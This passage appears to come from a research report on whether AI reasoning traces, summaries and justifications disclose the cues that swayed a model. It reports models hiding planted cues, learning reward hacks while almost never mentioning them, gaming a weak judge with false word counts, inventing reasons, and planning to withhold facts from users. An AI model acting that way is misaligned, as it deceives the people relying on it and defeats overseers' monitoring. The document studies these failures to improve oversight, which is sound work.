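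There is evidence on the other side. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped models after the first step of their reasoning and asked for an answer. They report that fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly already had the right answer at that point, and that accuracy rose gradually with further steps. This fits Boppana and colleagues' findings on GPQA, if the questions needed several steps. Models seem to commit early to an answer on questions they can answer without much working.

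The officer's question could be of either kind. Weighing ambiguous imagery takes some reasoning, but "is this still a command post?" is easy to answer if the model accepts the label without checking it. In that case, the model may have reached its answer before discussing the antenna.

### Can training raise disclosure?

Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would make a model disclose more of what influences its answers. They reasoned that a model that learns to rely on its trace to solve hard problems should also disclose more in it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding tasks, rewarding only correct results. Anthropic reports that disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, and much more training did not raise it further.

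Rewarding results can also teach a model to use a cue without disclosing it. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues, so it could score well without solving the problem (a *reward hack*). The model learned to use this hack on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it disclosed the hack less than 2% of the time. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a cue pointing to fish, the wrong answer. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the cue.

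More direct methods have done better, at least in small models. Jia and colleagues kept the usual rewards but changed how the model's parameters are updated, to make the model learn less from direct connections between the input and the answer. In CoT Gradient, the most consistent of their four methods, only positions in the trace contribute directly to the update.

They first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, each with a professor's guess that was right three times out of four. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, and its traces seldom mentioned the guess. All four methods made the traces mention it substantially more often. In a second task, the model had to repair faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. Three of the methods made the traces reveal the cheating much more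 often, but the model kept cheating.

The third experiment is the most relevant to the officer, because the model had no cues during training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems and then tested it on 1,000 other problems with wrong hints added. The model followed the hints about as often with CoT Gradient as without it. The share of hint-following traces that reflected the hint fell during ordinary training but rose with CoT Gradient, to about 90% on a measure that counts implicit mentions.

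So training can raise disclosure, and the gain can extend to cues that were not in the training. Because the rewards still depend only on results, this training also avoids, or at least reduces, the danger that OpenAI found when developers supervise the trace directly. But the largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and two of the four methods needed too many resources to use in the mathematics experiment. A ministry could ask its supplier whether it trains its models for disclosure, but these gains may not carry over to a large commercial model.

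The score can also rise without the model disclosing more. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper program that removes a hint the explanation does not credit and runs the model again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the check for credit is always correct, the score must be 100%, because every answer that still follows a hint comes with an explanation that credits it. This would help the officer, since an unacknowledged label could no longer decide the answer. With a real intelligence file, though, the program would have to work out which of many documents the explanation had left out, and removing them all might remove good evidence.

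### The newest models

Disclosure has become harder to measure in the most capable commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the test report a developer publishes with a new model) stated that the model used clues in the prompt substantially less often than earlier models, and in some settings essentially never, which made the test less informative. Fewer influenced answers would help the officer, whatever the traces disclose. But newer Claude models still follow planted cues, though less often when the cue is wrong, so whether their traces disclose that influence remains an open question.

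Disclosure may not improve with each generation of models. OpenAI has stated that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in September 2026, became less monitorable, meaning that a monitor reading them can detect less about the model's behaviour. Young's figures are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but this does not show that disclosure is improving, because the two studies used different cues and judges, and mostly different models.

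Outside researchers need the raw traces to determine whether Claude, GPT or Gemini discloses what changed its answer. Without them, researchers can plant a cue and see whether the answer changes, but they can look for the cue only in the summary. If it is missing, they cannot tell whether the model never wrote it down or the summariser dropped it.

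## What does the final justification leave out?

In the command-post case, the raw trace mentions the old label and the final justification does not. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, counted how often this happens in the 12 open-weight models from his other studies. He took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a cue to a wrong option, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words that refer to the cue. The answer is everything the model wrote for the user after its trace, including any reasons it gave.

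| Where the cue appears | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

For every 1,000 answers of this kind, a reviewer would find the cue in about 328 cases by reading only the answers and in about 878 by reading only the traces. Reading both would reveal about five more cases than reading the traces alone. The trace mentioned the cue in more than four out of five cases where the answer did not.

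### Differences between models and cues

The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The table covers eight of the 12 models and uses the rates that Young had reported for each text in *Lie to Me*. The other four models had trace-only shares between 32.2% and 58.9%.

| Model | Trace mentions cue | Answer mentions cue | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% | 94.7% |
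| gpt-oss-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% | 84.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% | 19.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, gpt-oss-120B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think disclosed the cue in their traces most often, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, but their answers almost never mention it. A ministry that chose one of these models for its open traces but showed its reviewers only the answers would have made a poor choice, because the reviewers would almost never see the cue disclosed.

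The kind of cue matters too. The next table lists the words Young counted as a mention of each cue. For the last cue, he added no text to the question and only moved the cued option to first place.

| Cue | Words that count as a mention | Influenced answers | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | previously, prior answer, consistent | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unauthorised access | unauthorized, stolen, leaked, confidential | 3,239 | 62.7% |
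| Grader | grader, scoring, evaluation | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | metadata, source, tagged | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Expert opinion | professor, expert, authority | 2,037 | 38.7% |
| Order of options | pattern, sequence | 186 | 40.9% |

When models followed the professor, they often disclosed it to the user, and the cue appeared in both texts in 58.8% of those cases. Only about 11% of answers mentioned the earlier-answer cue. The old label in the intelligence file resembles both cues, because an officer wrote it and it is also an earlier answer to the same question. We can't tell from these figures which rate would apply to it.

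### How much of the gap is real?

A search for single words misses some disclosures and counts some sentences that disclose nothing. The justification in the command-post case describes the antenna as "consistent with military communications". Young's list for the earlier-answer cue includes "consistent", so his search would wrongly count that sentence as a disclosure of the label.

Accidental matches were common when the options were reordered. The input in these cases contained no remark about a pattern, so the model had nothing to mention, yet about 62% of the cases had "pattern" or "sequence" in at least one of the two texts. Questions about biology or mathematics often use both words. Most of the matches were in the trace alone, probably because traces run to thousands of tokens and a stray word is more likely to appear in a longer text. Accidental matches can therefore create a gap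 between a long text and a short one even if the model discloses nothing in either.

They do not explain most of the gap. Words such as "unauthorized" and "professor" are much rarer in ordinary reasoning about an exam question, and the two cues that use them supply half of the data. Together, those cues have a trace-only share of 53.4%, almost the same as the overall figure. The Claude judge in Young's comparison of methods was stricter than the word search, finding disclosure in 69.7% of nearly the same traces, against 87.8%. Using the judge's figure for the traces and the word search for the answers still leaves a difference of 37 percentage points, down from 55. The judge would probably find fewer disclosures in the answers too.

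The search also misses real disclosures. In one answer, Step-3.5-Flash wrote that option D was correct "as indicated by the provided answer key". A reviewer would learn from this that the answer came from a key, but the search counts it as an omission because it contains none of the four words for the unauthorised-access cue. Young says the answer acknowledges the cue indirectly but conceals its nature, since it never mentions the unauthorised access.

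Some answers might have been the same without the cue. The definition in this paper requires only that the answer match the cued option and be incorrect, while the one in *Lie to Me* also required it to differ from the model's answer without the cue. The two papers' counts for the five worded cues differ by only 44 cases in total, so nearly all of the answers must have met the stricter condition.

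That condition still includes answers that changed by chance, because Young ran each question only once without the cue and did not correct for chance as Chen and colleagues did. The reordered-options cue gives a rough idea of how many there might be, since it had little effect and 186 answers still moved to the cued option. If chance produced as many moves for each of the six cues, it would account for about 11% of the 10,506 answers. Even if all of these were in the trace-only group, that group would still make up half of the remainder. This would affect the earlier-answer row most, because 186 is more than a quarter of its 652 cases.

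Some runs also reached an output length limit, which may have cut off the answer before it mentioned the cue. The limit affected about 6.5% of all cases and 27% of those from Step-3.5-Flash. If all of these cases were wrongly placed in the trace-only group, correcting the error would lower the group's share from 55.4% to about 49%.

The most serious weakness is that some of the answers counted as omissions were not justifications. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that, in the models with the widest gaps, most of the omissions were single-letter answers. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer. A reply of "C" leaves out the cue, but it also leaves out any other reason for the answer.

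Young did not publish the share of single-letter answers in the whole set, or rerun the test with an instruction to give reasons. Without the five models at the top of the table, the trace-only share falls to 33%. This figure is probably a better guide for a reviewer who receives reasons with each recommendation, although the remaining seven models may also have sometimes answered with only a letter. At that rate, when a trace contains a cue, the justification would leave it out about one time in three.

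When models did give reasons, some invented them. In a question about diabetic patients, the cue pointed to the wrong option, that they are less likely to have mineral deposits on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. Its answer instead gave the reason that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which would leave fewer minerals to form deposits. This reason was not in the trace. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two models whose answers most often mentioned the cue.

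The problem with the justification in the command-post case is harder to catch because nothing in it is made up. An officer who checks the antenna and the vehicles against the images will find the justification accurate, and may trust it more as a result.

### Why an answer may drop what the trace contains

The instruction to select one answer is the simplest explanation for many of the omissions in Young's data. This is a reasonable inference from the prompt and the single-letter answers, but Young did not test it by changing the instruction.

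Young offers a broader explanation as a hypothesis. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. The trace earns no reward of its own, so the model can write whatever helps there, including "the answer key says C". In the answer, it learns a clean style that leaves out hints and doubts. However, a reward that depends only on the chosen option doesn't favor one style of answer over another, so the hypothesis also needs some reward for answers that people like.

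Developers do use such rewards. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how these rewards affect a related kind of honesty. They asked models to summarise documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. Each document came in two versions, one with a claim the model agreed with and one with a claim it did not. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, or openly adds a disclaimer.

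They compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. On safety-related documents, 90.9% of Tulu-3 70B's summaries were faithful after training on example answers. That figure fell to 36.3% after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while those that visibly weakened it rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Training on preferences made the model change claims more often, mostly without telling the reader. This supports Young's explanation only by analogy, since a summary that changes a claim is a different failure from a justification that leaves out a cue.

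There is less evidence that models conceal cues on purpose. In one trace, gpt-oss-120B wrote that, to avoid confusion, it would not say in its final reasoning that option D was false. Young calls this direct evidence of planned suppression. The model did plan to keep something from the user, but the fact it planned to omit was that the option was wrong, and its stated motive was clarity. Young found such passages in only some of the cases he read.

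### Reasons given on request

An officer who distrusts a justification can ask the model to explain itself. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works by planting a reason in the trace. They asked three open-weight models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that the models included more than 99% of the time, which for the scientists was Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence.

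Some of the planted reasons were extreme, such as hatred of all humans, and others were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. Both kinds led models to omit the expected item. With a plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included it 43.6% of the time, but the two Qwen models did so less than 14% of the time. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. A reply counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

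| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Instead of the planted reason, the models gave respectable ones, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Deference to a colleague's label is closer to the plausible reasons than to the extreme ones, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for the officer. Its results vary too much between models to give her a general rule.

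These rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues call them lower bounds because their criterion excludes partial admissions. The rates may also include lists from which nothing was missing. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the answer had changed, but they report results for all 30,000 samples with a planted reason. If Einstein was on the list, the model could not truthfully explain his absence. Excluding such lists could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons to as much as 63%, but would raise the Qwen rates by about five points at most.

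The officer's situation differs from the experiment in ways that could help or hurt her. Her cue is in the file, whereas the planted reason was in the trace. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same kind of instruction in the user's message, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. A cue from outside the trace may therefore be easier to disclose, although an explicit instruction is much more noticeable than a label. On the other hand, the models in the experiment seem to have had access to their earlier reasoning, since one admission refers to an instruction in the model's private "think" section. The officer's software may drop the trace between turns, leaving the model with no record of having deferred to the label.

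Hao and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B while it wrote its explanations, and found activity along a direction associated with flattering the user. They conclude that the omissions are systematic. The correlation they report, 0.56, is the highest across the 50 questions, so it is weak evidence about a typical explanation. A correlation of this kind also cannot show that the model meant to deceive.

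### Confession reports

Late in 2025, OpenAI published a method for training a model to write a more honest text after its answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes the procedure, which the researchers applied to a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further prompt asks for a *confession* that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. Another model grades the confession for honesty alone. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of the training used this grading, and the rest rewarded ordinary performance.

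The confession does not change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect models to confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, the model might also fool the judge half the time by denying that it cheated. But an honest admission is easy to write and easy to check, because the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts it more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it.

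The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter from a chef whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted them. During training, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, although the same weak judge had graded them. The experiment also directly supports the idea that training affects what answers leave out, because rewards for satisfying a judge taught the model to write letters with false word counts.

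In 11 of 12 evaluations, the trained model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Five of these evaluations tested for *hallucination*, in which a model makes up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. More than one in five of its admissions were therefore false, and a reviewer who rejected every answer with an admission would reject some sound ones.

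The Decoder's *OpenAI tests "Confessions" to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of the stress tests. This figure seems to be a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it is compatible with the one evaluation in which the model confessed to less than half of its misbehaviour.

Models do not confess to things they do not know are wrong. The newsletter attributes every observed case in which GPT-5 failed to report a violation to confusion, not an attempt to hide it. It also warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this would favour models that lie about misbehaving as well as models that behave.

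The officer's main difficulty is that a confession reports on compliance with instructions, and relying on an old label breaks no rule unless somebody has written one against it. If asked for a confession, the model in the command-post case could honestly report that it had answered the question and followed every instruction. The operator could add an instruction to base the assessment only on this week's evidence, and relying on the label would then be something to confess. But this works only for influences that the operator has thought of in advance. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer people's questions honestly and still omit things nobody knew to ask about.

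They also compared confessions with traces on tests that measure whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which is close to the officer's problem. In many cases an automated monitor did worse reading the confession than reading the trace, though in some cases the confession helped. They describe this as a first attempt and expect confessions to do better at exposing cheating. One advantage of confessions over traces is that they work even when the model has written no trace.

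## What is lost when a trace is summarised?

An officer whose software runs on Claude, GPT or Gemini normally cannot read the raw trace, so a reasoning summary is the most she can see of the model's working. The summary shows her the old label only if the trace mentions it and the summariser keeps the mention. No published test appears to measure how often summarisers do that, but we can infer some limits on the rate from how companies make summaries and from what is known about traces and answers.

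### How companies make summaries

Anthropic's summariser works while the trace is still being written, and Google can also return Gemini's summaries in instalments. Summarising in instalments may lose disclosures. If a 30-page trace mentions the old label on page 2, a summariser that condenses page 2 before page 30 exists lacks the later text showing that the label settles the answer, so it may leave the label out. In Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the first few lines of a summary are fuller than the rest, so a label mentioned at the very start is probably more likely to be kept.

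Customers have little control over how a trace is summarised. With OpenAI's models, the integrator can choose a concise summary, a detailed one, or the most detailed that the model supports. The integrator can't use these settings to make the summariser look for anything in particular, such as reliance on another officer's judgement. OpenAI writes the summariser's instructions, can change them, and does not show them to customers.

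The summary service can also change or fail. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that seems to come from the company said missing summaries were "known and expected" for some requests to o3 and o3-pro, particularly those that gave the model tools. An officer's software would probably give the model at least a database search. The reply added that GPT-5 models had an improved summary pipeline. In a later thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a forum member confirmed that the concise setting had begun to return empty summaries for several newer models.

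Published prompts from two research projects show how much the hidden instructions could matter. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) turns old traces into notes that help a model with new problems. It gives a prompt that allows at most seven steps and tells the summariser to "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts". *MEMENTO* (2026) teaches models to compress their own earlier reasoning so that they can continue from it. Its prompt sets a target of about a tenth of the original length, but tells the summariser to keep assumptions and "Important rejected attempts" and not to repair mistakes.

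In the command-post case, the first prompt would probably leave out the repair shop, because the model considered that possibility and rejected it. The second would probably keep it, and might keep the label as an assumption. A reviewer needs to see the rejected alternatives and the mistakes, but neither project wrote its prompt for human reviewers, and she can't tell which kind of instructions produced the summary on her screen.

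The summary's style may also mislead a reader. OpenAI's sample summary, about the capital of France, is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so a reader could easily mistake the summariser's account of the model's notes for the notes themselves.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic says summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking. Google tells developers they can use Gemini's summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". Neither company cites a test of its claim in its guide.

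Anthropic's claim could be true and still not help the officer. The summary in the command-post case includes the fact that the model reviewed recent imagery and considered other uses of the building, which are arguably the key ideas, but it omits the label, which takes up one sentence of the trace and looks like a detail. Google's claim is harder to defend because even a raw trace may not show how a model reached its conclusion.

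### The limit set by the trace

A summariser that sees only the trace cannot report an influence that the trace omits, except by guessing. Information theory has a general result to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Let *X* record whether the label changed the answer, *C* be the trace and *S* the summary. If the summariser works from *C* alone, then

I(*X*; *S*) ≤ I(*X*; *C*)

so the summary carries no more information about the label's influence than the trace does, however capable the summariser is.

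For a cue like the label, this limit is low. When an earlier answer had swayed the model, the strict judge in Young's tests found disclosure in 35.5% of traces. By that standard, a summariser that kept every disclosure would reveal the cue in 35.5% of cases, and one that kept half would reveal it in about 18%.

A company could also give the summariser the input file. The summary might then mention the old label, but the summariser would have no evidence that the label had affected the answer. Suppose labels decide 30 answers out of 100 and leave no sign in the traces. A summariser that attributed every answer to the label would be wrong in the other 70 cases. The officer would learn as much from a permanent notice on her screen that old labels can influence the model.

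### How much has to survive?

Young's counts give a rough idea of how good a summariser has to be. Among 10,506 influenced answers, the trace mentioned the cue in 9,222 cases and the answer in 3,450. If a summariser keeps a fraction *k* of the trace's disclosures and adds none of its own, the summaries disclose the cue in 9,222 × *k* cases. They disclose more than the answers do only if

*k* > 3,450 / 9,222 ≈ 37%

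This break-even point varies a great deal between models and cues. The table works it out from the rates that Young reported.

| Influenced answers | Trace mentions cue | Answer mentions cue | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Without the five models with the widest gaps | about 84% | about 51% | 61% |
| Cue: expert opinion | 97.5% | about 59% | 60% |
| Cue: earlier answer | about 83% | about 11% | 13% |
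| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% | Any disclosure at all |

The second row may be the best guide for the officer. Many answers from those five models were single letters, and a summary easily discloses more than a single letter. But the officer receives recommendations with reasons attached, so a summary may have to keep about three-fifths of the trace's disclosures before she learns more from it than from the answer.

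The calculation also assumes that the same word search works equally well on all three texts. This is probably false, since a summariser paraphrases and may replace "professor" with "the user's source". It assumes as well that commercial models behave like the 12 open-weight ones, which Young's data can't confirm for Claude, Gemini or the GPT models that OpenAI sells through its API.

The officer reads the summary together with the answer, so the summary is useful to her only when it discloses something the answer leaves out. Suppose a summariser keeps a random 37% of all disclosures in the trace. It would recover about 2,180 of the 5,820 cues that appeared only in the trace, and the summary and answer together would disclose the cue in about 54% of cases, up from 33% for the answer alone. If it instead kept exactly the 3,402 disclosures that the answer also contains, which is also 37% of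 the total, the summary would add no disclosures to those in the answer.

The second outcome is extreme, but summarisers are unlikely to drop disclosures at random. OpenAI's summariser also blocks harmful content, and a remark that the model is relying on a stolen answer key seems more likely to trip that filter than a remark about an antenna. If the developer also trained the summariser to write clean, helpful prose, the summary may leave out the same awkward remarks that the final answer leaves out.

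### Summaries and traces compared

Some studies compare traces directly with their summaries, but they don't test for planted cues. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and a hand check of 33 summaries of Claude and GPT reasoning on mathematics problems found that some misstated the reasoning. Such mistakes would matter to the officer even if the summary left nothing out. If "the building could be a headquarters" in the trace becomes "the building is a headquarters" in the summary, she won't see the doubt that might have made her look again.

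Other researchers have had to study summaries because they could not see the traces. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems that need long chains of inference. The researchers could read the traces of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open-weight model, but had only summaries for GPT-5.5, the best model overall. When GPT-5.5 wrongly decided that a conclusion did not follow, its summaries typically showed a correct start to the chain, followed by a false claim that the input lacked a necessary fact. Such a summary could result from the model misreading the input or from the summariser garbling a longer, more careful search.

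A shorter text can disclose as much as a longer one. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to write shorter traces. Most scored worse on one test of faithfulness, which measures whether the trace predicts the model's answers to related inputs, though some methods cut the length by 40% to 65% without lowering the score. The shorter traces acknowledged biasing cues at about the same rate as the longer ones had. This is mildly encouraging, but the model that used the cue wrote these traces, whereas a summariser has to judge which remarks mattered in a trace it did not write.

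*When the Chain Breaks* describes an automated tool that can check a summary step by step if the summary contains dozens of steps, though at a coarser level than with a raw trace. The tool looks for errors in the reasoning, so it could find a bad inference about the antenna but probably wouldn't detect that the summariser had removed a label.

The missing test would be easy to run on an open-weight model. Researchers would plant cues, keep the cases where a cue influenced the answer and the trace disclosed it, have a second model summarise those traces, and count the summaries that still disclose the cue. The result would apply only to the summariser they used. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the test on their own summarisers, and a ministry could ask for the results before signing a contract.

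A ministry could also plant cues in its own test files and count how often the summary discloses them when the answer changes. This would help the officer estimate how often an influenced answer reaches her with no sign of the influence. The test would not distinguish the model's omissions from the summariser's, but she doesn't need that distinction.

### The case for summaries

Summaries save a lot of reading time. A trace of 10,000 tokens is roughly 7,500 words, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. A summary a fifth as long takes about six minutes. An officer with several recommendations to review might have time to finish all the summaries but none of the traces.

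Summaries are also better organised than raw traces. *Gemini 2.5*, the announcement that introduced Google's summaries to its API, says they arrange raw thoughts under headers, with key details and a note of actions such as tool use. A record of which databases the model searched is useful to a reviewer and easy to miss in a long trace. *When the Chain Breaks* lists reducing information overload and leakage of sensitive material among the aims of such summaries. The second aim has some importance in intelligence work, because a trace may repeat details about sources that not everyone who sees the recommendation is cleared to know.

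But the companies designed their summaries mainly for the general public. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained about losing the raw thoughts. A reply apparently from Google staff argued that very few people read thoughts in the Gemini app and that summaries made a better product for everyone else. That may be right for a consumer app, but reading the reasoning is part of the officer's job.

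An operator that runs an open-weight model can write the summariser's instructions itself instead of accepting a company's choices. It could tell the summariser to list every item in the file that the trace gives as a reason, include other people's judgements, and quote the sentence in which each one appears. In the command-post case, such a summary would contain the words "so I'll go with it still being one". The officer could check the quotation against the stored trace in a few seconds, though she would still depend on the model having written that sentence in the trace.

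## What can people learn by reading a raw trace?

The raw trace shows the officer everything a summariser might have left out, but she has to read it herself. Studies of readers suggest that she could tell which facts the model considered, and perhaps what it was trying to do. She would be much worse at working out which remark led the model to its conclusion, unless the model wrote that down.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

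Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used 30 traces in which two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw the problem and the trace up to a target sentence. They then chose which of four marked earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write a different target sentence. Eighty people answered 50 questions each. All had a bachelor's degree or higher and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

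To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and made the model write the next sentence again. The next sentence depended on the deleted one if its meaning changed. The researchers fixed the settings so that the same input always gave the same output, which meant that only the deletion could cause a change. A second model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted only clear cases, and they found no errors when they checked the ratings of 200 sentences.

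In the paper's own example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly distance. The trace restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and continues "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," appears three sentences later. The right answer is the remark about breaking the problem down, because when the researchers deleted it, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target. Many readers would probably choose the restatement, because it contains the same fact as the target. Participants saw the start of the replacement sentence as a hint.

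Participants scored 29.0% on average, about two more right answers in 50 questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had a background in science or technology, were familiar with reasoning texts, or used AI often did no better than others. Participants spent a median of 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

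Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in those traces drew readers towards the wrong sentences.

Pooling the answers helped a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the body gives 40% throughout, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number. With so few questions, someone guessing at random would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time.

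### What the removal test measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value. This advice is sensible, but the test is harsher than the officer's task in some ways.

One problem is that a trace can repeat the same fact. Another question in the test is about sheep in three cities, and the target is "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Readers most often chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This was wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier sentence changed nothing. The readers who chose it had correctly identified a fact that the calculation used. The same would happen in the command-post case if the trace mentioned the old label twice. Even if the trace mentioned the label only once,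 the model could read it in the file after the researchers deleted it from the trace.

The test also measures a change in the next sentence, which may not affect the answer. If the model had started the sprint problem differently, it would probably still have reached 540 metres, since both models solved all 15 problems. An officer cares much more about what changed the answer than about why the model mentioned the antenna before the vehicles.

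The problems were easy so that participants could follow them without special knowledge, which makes the low scores hard to blame on the subject matter. But a model may not need its trace to solve an easy problem, and the links between the trace's sentences may be looser than in hard problems, where each step depends on the last. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other fields but have not tested any.

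Some results should still worry a reviewer. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculated a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on the calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total. A reader could easily take the question as a sign that the model had noticed an error in its arithmetic. Boppana and colleagues' probes suggest that visible changes of mind often accompany real changes inside the model, but the text may not show what prompted them.

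The officer's trace is easier to read than these because the model wrote down its reason: "so I'll go with it still being one." She needs only to notice the sentence. Suppose that the model had instead written this:

> There's an antenna on the roof and two vehicles. An officer labelled it "command post" three weeks ago. Hardly anyone goes in or out, but a headquarters can be quiet. It's probably still a command post.

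This trace mentions the label, so she can check it. But she would have to guess how much the label mattered, and the results of Levy and colleagues suggest she would guess poorly. She would probably give the most weight to whatever evidence seemed best to her.

### Interactive displays

Software can make a trace easier to follow. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sends a trace to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divides it into phases, such as defining the problem, exploring a solution, checking it and settling on an answer, and writes a short summary of each. The reader can click on a phase to see its parts, and click again to see the original sentences. The phases appear as blocks in one version of the display and along a timeline in another.

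Eighteen people from a university each read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one in each of the two displays and one as plain scrolling text, and answered nine questions about each trace. The problems were a short sum, a logic puzzle and a question about dates in a passage of medieval history.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary of the model's strategy, 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
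| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking, in percentage points (median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Readers who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Ease of the task, 1 to 7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload, 0 to 100, lower is better (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Readers who judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
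| Readers who preferred this format | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The displays made the work feel easier and probably helped readers describe the model's strategy, though 18 people is a small sample. The large difference in how well readers estimated the share of checking means little, because the displays showed it directly. The time readers took did not differ significantly. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring an unfamiliar display, or that clicking through it used up any time they saved on reading.

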